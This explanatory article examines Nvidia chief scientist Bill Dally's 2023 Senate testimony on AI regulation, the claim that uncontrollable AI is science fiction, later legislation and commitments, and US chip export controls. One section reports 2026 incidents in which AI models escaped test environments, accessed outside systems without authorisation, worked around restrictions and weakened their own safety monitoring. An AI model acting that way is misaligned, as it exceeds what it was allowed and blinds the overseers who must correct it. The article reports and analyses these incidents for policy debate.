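# Bill Dally's 2023 Senate testimony and Nvidia's position on AI oversight

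## What did Bill Dally tell the Senate about regulating AI?

On 12 September 2023 Bill Dally, chief scientist of the American chip company Nvidia, testified to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that was preparing legislation on artificial intelligence. Developers had built many of the best-known AI models on Nvidia's processors, so the company had a large stake in any new rules. Dally argued that government should regulate how people use AI because it could not effectively control who builds it. He also told the senators that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction and that no nation or company controls a chokepoint in AI development. Congress has not passed the law the subcommittee's leaders wanted, and in late 2026 senators were still arguing over many of the questions they had asked him.

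Dally joined Nvidia as chief scientist in January 2009, after 12 years at Stanford University, where he chaired the computer science department. By 2023 he also ran Nvidia's research division. He had published more than 250 papers and four textbooks and held 120 patents, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), the printed record of the hearing.

### GPUs, compute and two kinds of licence

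Nvidia started in 1993 as one of dozens of startups making 3D graphics hardware for computer games. Its main product since 1999 has been the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A GPU does many calculations in parallel, while an ordinary processor works through its instructions largely one after another. Games need this because they have to work out the colours of millions of pixels at once. Neural networks, the layered mathematical structures behind modern AI, need it too because training them consists mostly of multiplications and additions, many of which can run in parallel.

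Dally (2023), in *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, described Nvidia's move from games to AI as a long-term bet. In 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let researchers program GPUs for work other than graphics. In 2012 researchers used two Nvidia GPUs and 14 million images to train AlexNet, a model that won the annual image-recognition contest by a wide margin. OpenAI later built GPT-3, the language model that led to ChatGPT, on thousands of Nvidia GPUs.

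"Compute" is the processing power used to train or run a model. Lawmakers have taken an interest in it because the amount used in training roughly indicates how capable a model is likely to be. The most capable models are usually called "frontier models", but Dally used the term more narrowly, for a coming generation that would "vastly exceed the capabilities of anything we have today". He urged special care with these models and expressly excluded the ChatGPT, Bard, Ernie and Llama of 2023 from the term.

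An AI licence would be government permission to build, release or use an AI system, whereas an export licence is permission to sell particular goods, such as a GPU, to a buyer abroad. Since October 2022, the United States had restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

### The hearing and the framework

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, which was the third in a series. Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The other senators present were the Democrats Amy Klobuchar, Mazie Hirono and Jon Ossoff and the Republicans John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn. Dally testified alongside Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

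Four days earlier Blumenthal and Hawley had announced a framework for an AI law, as Inside Privacy reported in *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The version that Senator Blumenthal's office published fills one page and has five parts:

- **Licensing.** Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, with GPT-4 as the example, or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit them.
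- **Liability.** People whom an AI system harmed could sue its maker. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI.
- **National security.** Export controls and sanctions would limit transfers of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.
- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose essential facts about training data, accuracy and limitations. Users would learn when they were dealing with an AI system, and providers would watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means.
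- **Consumers and children.** People would have a right to human review of important AI decisions about them, and Congress would set strict limits on generative AI involving children.

Blumenthal opened the hearing by saying he hoped to achieve legislation by the end of the year.

### Existing law first

Dally never told the subcommittee whether he supported the framework. His written testimony started from existing laws that already cover uses of AI. A medical chatbot must comply with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, employers who use AI in hiring must obey discrimination law, and lenders that use AI tools must follow the same lending rules as others. Driving, flying, medicine, banking and engineering already require some form of licence. Dally wanted AI services in high-risk sectors to be licensed too, with lighter requirements for applications that could do less harm. He wrote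 that the thousands of startups working on AI models "can and should be regulated as any other business".

Dally was less definite in person than in writing. In his written testimony, he said AI services in high-risk sectors "should be" subject to licensing requirements. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said at the hearing that they "could be" subject to "enhanced licensing and certification requirements when necessary". He did not define "when necessary". The spoken version adds certification, and "enhanced" may suggest something beyond today's sector licences, but it commits Nvidia to less. No senator asked him about the difference.

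Neither version includes a licensing requirement for the underlying model. For frontier models, Dally proposed that policymakers "work with industry to address concerns", and he called the White House's voluntary commitments, which Nvidia endorsed that day, a solid start. The framework, by contrast, would have required the developer of a model like GPT-4 to register regardless of how its customers used the model.

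### The medical procedure and the building's temperature

The most useful exchange was about how a statute should define what it covers. Ossoff asked what standard or measure of power the law should use to separate models that need a licence from those that anyone may deploy freely.

Dally called regulating AI a tough question. He said lawmakers had to weigh a model's risks against the need to let academics and entrepreneurs with a good idea deploy models "without huge barriers". When Ossoff pressed him for a definition, Dally said it depended on the application. A patient may suffer badly if a model that determines a medical procedure goes wrong, while a faulty model controlling a building's temperature would only use a little too much power or make the people inside less comfortable. Dally said government should regulate uses where the consequences of failure are high, as in the medical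 example.

The example works because each model has a single use, whereas a general-purpose model can have many. A hospital and a building manager might both use the same language model. Under Dally's approach, the hospital's medical service would need a licence, but the model's developer might not. That has some merit, since the hospital knows what the system is for and the developer may not. The approach is much weaker against deliberate misuse, because someone trying to make a weapon would not apply for a licence. Smith had raised this problem a few minutes earlier, when he imagined an academic's open-source model that does only four things well, compared with GPT-4's 10,000, and needs fewer Nvidia GPUs, but could help someone create the next pandemic virus.

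Ossoff then asked how regulation could work without international law, given that a dangerous model, once trained, is easy to move. Dally agreed that models are portable. He said the parameters of even very large models, the numbers that training adjusts, would fit on a large USB drive, and that people could train models in a data centre anywhere in the world. (GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which does fit on such a drive.) He concluded that government could effectively regulate only use and deployment. He said that if people could not create models in the United States, they would create them elsewhere, and the country would lose its best researchers.

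That conclusion does not quite follow from the fact that a model can fit on a USB drive, because such a model is also hard to police in use. Ossoff had just asked how anyone could know who was loading one onto an offline device. Creating a large model, however, takes a lot of hardware in one place. Dally himself said GPT-3 took thousands of GPUs. His argument therefore depends on his other claim, that developers could simply move abroad. They could do so only if they could get enough good chips there, and his chokepoint claim depends on the same question.

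### Where Smith and Hartzog disagreed

Microsoft wanted more regulation than Nvidia did. Smith praised the framework and asked for an independent agency, with licences both for the most advanced models and for high-risk uses. He compared the model licence to the Federal Aviation Administration certifying that a Boeing plane is safe before United Airlines can fly it. The developer of a future "GPT-12" would likewise need a licence before releasing it. When Ossoff asked whether he meant a licence to train, sell or use a model, Smith said he mostly meant a licence to deploy one, though developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended.

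Smith and Dally agreed on several points. Both wanted the main controls to apply at deployment, and both wanted existing regulators to keep their roles. Smith, for example, did not want to move drug approvals from the FDA to a new AI agency. Both also worried about small developers. Smith warned against a licence so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one, and Dally wanted AI tools to be widely available, "not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". But Smith, unlike Dally, would have required a licence for an advanced model before anyone had chosen a use for it. Nvidia had a commercial reason to resist this, since it sells GPUs to the companies and researchers who build models, and barriers to building them would hold back sales. Dally did not give this as a reason, and Nvidia's interest does not make his argument wrong.

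Hartzog raised a deeper objection, telling the senators that audits, assessments and certifications are necessary but amount to "half measures", because companies can reduce them to box-checking and leave their business models unchanged. He said the same of transparency, bias mitigation and ethical principles. Much of Dally's evidence of Nvidia's good conduct consisted of such measures. He described NeMo Guardrails, free software that blocks inappropriate prompts and intercepts offensive answers, along with documentation for each model and tests for bias, such as whether a model assumes that a doctor is a man.

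Hartzog also rejected the idea that there are no bad AI systems, only bad users. He wanted lawmakers to regulate design, using established doctrines such as product liability for defective designs, and to impose duties of loyalty and care on companies. He wanted outright bans on emotion recognition, biometric surveillance in public places, predictive policing and social scoring. Dally's scheme sorts uses by how much damage a model would do if it "goes awry." For Hartzog, the worst case may be a surveillance system that works perfectly, which Dally's test would miss.

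### Deepfakes

Dally preferred disclosure to a ban on deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or voices that pass for real. Klobuchar told him about a family with a son in the Marines that had received a call from a fake voice asking for money. Dally recommended provenance systems, in which a camera or audio recorder attaches a digital signature to each recording so that anyone can later check that it is genuine. Watermarks would identify synthetic material. He said that the two together, with some public education, could help people tell real from fake.

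On the day of the hearing, Senators Klobuchar and Hawley and two colleagues introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. Dally shared their concern about the coming campaign, but he said that AI-generated content is speech and that a ban would set "a dangerous precedent". He told Senator Kennedy that people should in most cases have a right to know that a machine made what they are watching. He said he would probably also want to know who owned the machine, but he was not sure the law should require that disclosure.

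Smith leaned the same way on altered campaign videos, and thought it more reasonable to relabel them than to take them down. Hartzog favoured bright-line rules against deceptive political ads, although he too was nervous about broad bans on speech. In practice, labels are weak because they depend on people being honest enough to apply them. The caller in Klobuchar's story would not have watermarked the voice, and the family would have needed to know that a missing signature was a bad sign.

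### The written answers

After the hearing, Hawley sent Dally three questions, and Dally answered each in a single sentence in *Questions for the Record*. He said that if an invasion of Taiwan disrupted Nvidia's suppliers there, the company would need to find other sources for a wide range of components and services. He said that to keep its access to semiconductors, the United States should ensure secure access to manufacturing around the world, including in Taiwan, Korea and at home. Asked what legislation or policies would keep the country ahead in AI, he recommended policies that let every industry benefit from AI and that keep markets worldwide "open for U.S. firms to compete and lead".

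He named no bill and did not mention AI safety in any of the three. The call for open markets is also in tension with the framework's section on national security, under which Congress would have closed some of those markets to American hardware.

### What became of the framework

The framework has not become law, but Hawley and Blumenthal have introduced separate bills that cover parts of it. In July 2025, they introduced a bill on data rights and the use of copyrighted works in AI training (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, 2025). In October 2025, they introduced a bill that would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025).

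The bill closest to the licensing proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which the pair introduced that September. It would apply to any system whose training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not introduce licensing immediately, but would give the Energy Secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements.

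Under this bill, the ban would apply at deployment, where Dally thought regulation could work. But the threshold is based on the amount of compute, so any model above it would need testing, whether it was used to plan surgery or to control heating. Smith's small but dangerous model would fall below the threshold and wouldn't need testing.

Blackburn, who had questioned Dally in 2023, became a cosponsor of S 2938 in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News's *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). In September, after AI agents had broken into public websites, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. Solender (2026) quoted their letter in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*: "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections. Wider talks in the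 Senate had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections.

At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support the testing bill. The day before, the White House had announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding", as Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley was planning another bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

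## Was Dally right that uncontrollable AI is science fiction?

Dally wanted to handle frontier models through cooperation with industry, without licences, and he told the senators that uncontrollable AI was science fiction. That was accurate in 2023, when nobody had built a machine that could match people at everything, let alone lost control of one. His argument that people will always keep control is much weaker, and it does not account for incidents that AI companies reported in 2026.

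Dally testified that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that equals or exceeds human abilities in every relevant respect. Dally gave no opinion on whether or when anyone would build AGI, although in some summaries of the hearing he dismisses AGI itself.

Blumenthal misheard him in another way. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he took Dally to mean that autonomous AI was science fiction, and replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true". Dally corrected him, saying he had meant AGI that gets out of control and that people already used autonomous AI in vehicles "all the time". Blumenthal had also asked how to counter the public's perception of the danger, "whether it's fact-based or not", which made the question easier than it needed to be. Dally answered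 that people should keep a human in the loop. The five-minute round then ended, and no senator raised the point with him again.

### The argument and its weak steps

Dally set out his reasoning more fully in writing. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is a software program, "not a nuclear reactor".
2. Developers choose the tasks and train the model to perform them, and it can do only what they train it to do.
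3. A model can affect only the things its outputs connect to.
4. People make those connections, so people decide how much power a model has.
5. Wherever a mistake could do grave harm, people can keep a human in the loop, meaning someone who must approve an output before it takes effect.

Dally gave the example of a model trained to answer questions. Even if it could explain how to fly an aircraft, he argued, it would have no way to commandeer one. At the hearing, he said that humans "in the critical loops" would stop AI from shutting down the power grid or making planes fall out of the sky.

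AI is software, but that does little to show that it can be controlled. A computer worm is also software, and it can spread to machines its author doesn't know about.

Dally wrote that an AI "can do only what we train it to do". On the same page, he conceded that frontier models "may possess unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities", depending on their size and how developers train them. Both statements can be true only if "what we train it to do" includes whatever training happens to produce, and in that case the first statement gives no assurance that AI will stay controllable. He left the concession out of his spoken statement.

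He sensibly concluded from it, in writing, that developers should not release frontier models before they are safe and "doing exactly what we want them to do". But it is difficult to tell when a model meets that standard. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had told the same subcommittee in July 2023 that it was hard to detect all of a system's bad behaviours without first deploying it widely, "which is what creates the risk", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record.

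Dally granted that developers might not predict everything a model would do, but said that the way they build and connect it limits what it can do. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who testified beside Amodei, listed four things that governments could act on: who has access to powerful systems, whether the systems act as intended, how capable they are, and their "scope of action", by which he meant the harm they can do directly, for instance through the internet, or indirectly through people. Of these four, Dally's argument relies almost entirely on limiting the scope of action.

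The argument works for a model on an isolated computer whose output nobody reads. But people read a chatbot's output and act on it. Hawley raised an example at the hearing, where Dally was also a witness. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Smith replied that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system, that Microsoft had not envisioned such a use, and that it had fixed the problem by the next day. The episode gives some support to both sides. Presumably nobody had trained the chatbot to do this, and its only connection to the journalist was a screen, but Microsoft could still correct it quickly.

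### Will people stay in the loop?

The most practical part of Dally's written answer is that people "can keep a human in the loop for any activity we wish". This is true, but they may not want to, because having someone approve every action costs money and slows things down. Much of the appeal of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, is that nobody has to approve each step.

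When Dally corrected Blumenthal, he said that a person should stand between a model's output and any grievous harm it might do. But he had just offered self-driving cars as an example of ordinary, acceptable AI. Such a car can kill someone, and its model is meant to control the steering and brakes without a driver's approval.

In his written testimony, Dally assumed that people will keep doing the jobs in which AI assists them. He wrote that AI would "never replace your human doctor or nurse" and would not eliminate the need for professionals in business, finance or law. It would also ease a shortage of programmers by making them more productive. If he is right, humans will stay in the loop in many jobs without anyone having to require it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was less hopeful. He told the subcommittee that lawyers, writers and artists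 were already under threat and that substantial dislocation was likely in the medium term (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). On his forecast, employers would take people out of many loops for ordinary business reasons, without AI having to seize control.

Smith shared Dally's hope that the worst threats would "remain part of science fiction", but he thought some engineering would be needed to keep them there. He asked for safety brakes on any AI system that controls critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid, the water supply or all the self-driving cars on the roads. He compared these brakes to the circuit breaker in every house. He later told Ossoff that such safety systems might be in the model, the application that uses it, the data centre, or all three.

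A brake suits fast systems better than Dally's human approver does, because the system can run by itself until something goes wrong. But a brake only works if a person or another program notices the fault in time.

### Russell's case on control

Russell testified in July beside Amodei and Bengio, seven weeks before Dally. He described the problem as how to keep power forever over entities that will eventually become more powerful than people. Dally's argument is about what people connect a model to, while Russell was more concerned with what a capable system would do to achieve its objective.

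Russell explained that engineers usually build AI by giving a machine an objective and letting it find ways to achieve it. If they specify the objective badly, a more capable machine pursues the wrong thing more effectively. He called this the King Midas problem. His example was the software that chooses what people see on social media. Companies trained it to maximise clicks, and he argued that it learned to manipulate users into becoming more predictable. A more intelligent system could also prevent people from interfering, acquire resources and deceive people about its intentions, because all of these help it achieve its objective.

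Russell thought language models might be worse in one respect, because they could pick up goals that their developers would have no way to identify. The models learn by imitating human writing, and human writers have goals, such as persuading a reader or finding a spouse. He thought the Bing chatbot's declarations of love to the journalist might be an example of a model picking up such a goal.

He also answered the point about connections by noting that AI systems could already send email, post on social media, hire people and buy things online, including services such as DNA synthesis. A project called Auto-GPT had turned GPT-4 into a system that could carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for a person. Even in 2023, therefore, Dally's picture of a model that answers questions and has no way to act on the world was a poor guide to where AI was going.

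Some of Russell's evidence was weak. He admitted that nobody could run large experiments on social media manipulation because the companies would not cooperate, so he relied on theory and simulations. His suggestion that language models had goals of their own was a conjecture. He did not think they were AGI, and he listed several missing breakthroughs, including a consistent internal model of the world and the ability to plan over long periods.

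He rejected the inference that people could therefore relax. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in *The Times* the next morning and then thought of the nuclear chain reaction while on a walk. The anecdote is a fair reply to anyone who treats "science fiction" as a reason not to prepare, but it doesn't show that AGI is coming, and many things that experts called impossible have stayed impossible.

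Russell wanted a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. He also wanted regulators to recall systems that broke the rules.

### What the 2026 incidents change

Three years after Dally's testimony, Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

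Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, covered actions on real websites. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The same month, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that two OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

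In these incidents, Dally's point about connections holds only literally. The models' outputs reached only what they were connected to, through networks that people had built, but the people running the tests had not meant to connect them to those particular systems. On the internet, access to one machine can lead to many others through a security flaw or a careless permission. Dally's argument depends on people deciding everything a model connects to, and they no longer do once a model can find such routes.

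The idea that a model does only what developers train it to do holds up less well. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and it is hard to believe that Anthropic meant to teach Claude to get round the company's own restrictions. This looks like the unexpected behaviour that Dally conceded was possible.

Dally's proposal to keep a human in the loop is harder to assess. An agent that works through a task by itself does not wait for a person to approve each step, so Dally could fairly say that his safeguard was missing. But he proposed it only for critical applications, and a company running a routine test would hardly have considered it critical. To decide where a human is needed, a developer has to know in advance which outputs could do serious harm, which is difficult if new capabilities are hard to detect. The OpenAI cases raise a further worry, because people cannot stop something that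 their monitoring no longer shows them.

None of this amounts to uncontrollable AGI. The companies found out what had happened and could still restrict their systems. Their judgements of severity deserve some caution, because a company has an interest in calling its own incident minor, but neither described permanently losing control of a model. Dally's conclusion still holds today, but his reasons for it no longer offer much assurance about more capable models.

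### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia's safety measures in 2023 dealt mainly with what its own models wrote. That April it released NeMo Guardrails, filtering software that developers could choose to use. It also had internal guidance on managing its models' risks, and a model card documenting each model's origin and training data. Dally told Klobuchar that testing depended on the use. For BioNeMo, a version of Nvidia's language model for medicine, he said the company wanted to be sure that the advice was safe. Such measures help with bad answers but are less suited to an agent that looks for a way around a restriction.

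On the day of the hearing, Nvidia and seven other companies endorsed the White House's voluntary commitments, a set of eight that seven AI developers had accepted in July. Signatories promised to test products before deployment, protect their models against hackers and insiders, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House meant the commitments to last until regulation was in place. Blumenthal had called them "unspecific and unenforceable" at the July hearing, and Russell pointed out that, for several kinds of unacceptable behaviour, the companies promised only to "give significant attention" to the issue.

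The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is more specific. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, signed it, as did Amodei and leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control, which Mascellino described:

- Internal controls would monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
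- An internal team would check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board would receive reports from all of them.

On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies would only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

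The accord creates no new legal requirements, although its text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since the accord adds an outside auditor to what Nvidia accepted in 2023. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the accord sets no legal penalty for ignoring the auditor's findings.

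The accord also addresses the possibility that Dally had played down. According to The Jerusalem Post, the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Dally had assured senators in 2023 that an AI "resides exactly where we put it". Nvidia has now agreed to guard against such unexpected access, but Huang's signature is not a formal retraction of Dally's claim, since six companies signed the same two-page text and some of them had incidents to answer for.

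None of these commitments is legally binding, and all concern AI models. Nvidia builds models, but the developers who buy its GPUs train far more. An auditor could approve every model Nvidia makes without examining how customers use its chips.

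## Does anyone control a chokepoint in AI chips?

Dally's case for regulating only the use of AI depends on his claim that nobody controls a chokepoint, a stage of production so concentrated that whoever controls it can deny the product to others. He was right that other companies make AI chips. But three years after his testimony, China still cannot make enough of them to replace Nvidia's, so the United States and its allies have more control than he acknowledged.

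### The last exchange of the hearing

Towards the end of the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal asked Smith whether Microsoft could prevent misuse of its technology in China. Smith replied that the United States led in GPUs, cloud infrastructure and the large models that other products build on, and probably needed export controls that tied the three together. He gave the example of a country other than China about which Washington had "some qualms". Nvidia could export chips there for a data centre run by a trusted, licensed company. The operator would have to know its customers, as banks do, and guardrails would rule out certain uses.

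Blumenthal compared the problem to nuclear proliferation. He said the United States cooperates with adversaries on nuclear safety but does everything it can to stop American companies from helping Chinese or Russian nuclear programmes, partly by restricting "chokepoint technologies" for enrichment. He asked where to draw the line on AI hardware.

Dally asked to comment. There "really isn't a chokepoint", he said, and his argument, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, has four steps:

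1. Other companies in America, Asia and Europe make chips that can do AI.
2. Buyers who cannot get chips from Nvidia will get them from those companies.
3. Software makes chips useful, and engineers will write it for whichever chip becomes standard.
4. That chip will then dominate, and leadership in the technology will pass from the United States to the country that makes it. He picked Singapore as an example.

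He did not say that the government should have no controls. He asked for a balance between national security and keeping the American lead.

Smith accepted that the point was important, but he did not want to look back in retirement and say that Microsoft had done something bad because somebody else would have done it anyway. If a company turned down sales to stop abuses of people's rights, he said, "that's the best reason in the world to lose some business". Dally was predicting what buyers would do, while Smith was talking about what a seller should be willing to do, so Smith's answer does not refute Dally's. But Dally could be right about the buyers without having shown that Nvidia should sell to them.

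Nuclear export controls did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from building a bomb, but their supporters still value them for making the work slower and more expensive. Dally's answer missed that chip controls could be worth having for the same reason, even if China eventually manages without American chips. The comparison is imperfect, since GPUs, unlike enrichment centrifuges, are commercial products with mostly civilian uses.

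Dally's argument about software also supports both sides of the chokepoint question. If engineers' habits are strong enough to move leadership to another country, they also make it hard to leave Nvidia, because nearly two decades of AI software runs on CUDA. A buyer whom Washington has cut off may have to switch anyway, but it will probably lose time doing so.

### Chips made to fit the rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule required a licence to send China any chip that reached two limits at once, one on processing power and the other on how fast it exchanges data with other chips (600 gigabytes a second). Nvidia's A100 reached both. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at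 only 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it slowed the links on its newer H100 in the same way and sold the result as the H800.

These chips were legal and very useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report of December 2024. So when Dally testified, the controls that Blumenthal called a "first step" still let Nvidia sell China chips with most of the computing power of its best products.

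On 17 October 2023, five weeks after the hearing, BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and relied mainly on total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence, including the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China.

The H20's published specifications give 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and the H200, a much stronger chip that Nvidia sells worldwide, does 1,979 trillion. (Nvidia advertises twice that for the H200, but the higher figure assumes that the chip can skip many zeros, and the rule does not count it.) So:

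- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368, about half the threshold.
- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, about 3.3 times the threshold.

The H20's score was deliberate. The 2023 rule also restricted some weaker chips based on their performance density, or performance per square millimetre. One of these limits began at a score of 2,400, and the H20 scored 32 points below it. Another began at a score of 1,600 but applied only to chips with a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's is about 2.9.

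| Chip | Total processing performance | Data exchange with other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 |

The H20 calculates slowly, but its memory is faster than the H800's. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference, or running a trained model, because a chip producing text has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20, or any other chip with its memory speed or data links, to China.

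The US government reversed its position in July 2025 and promised to grant licences. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia would hand over 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December he said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

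In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second, which includes the H200 but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The 4,800 threshold stayed in place, so an H200 still needs a licence, but Nvidia now has a realistic chance of getting one.

The government collects its 25% as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia must bring the chips into the United States and pay the tariff before sending them to China. Taxing the chips as imports has a legal advantage because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

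In December 2026 the licensing policy was still in force, but Nvidia had stopped using it. On 17 November Colette Kress, the company's chief financial officer and then also its interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, such as the H200, to China. She gave no reason. Nvidia reinstated Huang later that month, and he continued to defend the sales.

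Washington was tightening other rules at the same time. Blumenthal had warned in 2023 that the Chinese military could rent a supercomputer from a cloud provider. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. The rule also extends licensing to advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, which was Dally's hypothetical example of a new chip power. There is an exception for qualifying American companies. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025.

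### What Nvidia lost, and who took it away

Kress's statements to investors show what the controls have cost Nvidia. In November 2023 she said that China and the other places affected by the new rule had provided 20% to 25% of data-centre revenue. When the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use. It also lost $2.5 billion in sales that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next.

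Nvidia's business in China did not recover after the reopening. The company sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and Kress said large orders had not come because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. A year later, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in a quarter, about 2.2% of its total data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the same period.

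American policy is only part of the cause, because Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia in December 2024 over its purchase of the networking company Mellanox, and announced a preliminary finding against it in September 2025. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales to China again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had "backdoors" that could track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied this. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and the *Financial Times* reported in September that they had told large firms to stop buying another chip Nvidia had made for China.

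Chinese authorities also restricted imports of the H200. Nvidia reported that the restrictions had prevented it from selling all the H200s its licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Several big Chinese internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each. But about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne.

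The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If $2.4 billion had paid for them all, each would have cost $4,000, but an H200 normally sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sales to China, or perhaps the estimate is too high.

Dally predicted that buyers denied chips by American controls would turn to rivals. His argument did not anticipate that the Chinese government would also keep buyers from purchasing American chips, which makes the effect of the American controls hard to isolate. Huawei launched its first Ascend AI chips before the 2022 rule, and Beijing already wanted to depend less on foreign technology, so unrestricted sales might have slowed the move to Chinese chips without stopping it.

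### Other chips exist, but are there enough?

Dally was right that Nvidia has competitors. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed, and Amazon, AMD, and China's Huawei and Cambricon also make AI chips. But export controls also apply to most of the American alternatives, so those don't help a Chinese buyer. The January 2026 licensing policy, for example, covers AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia's H200.

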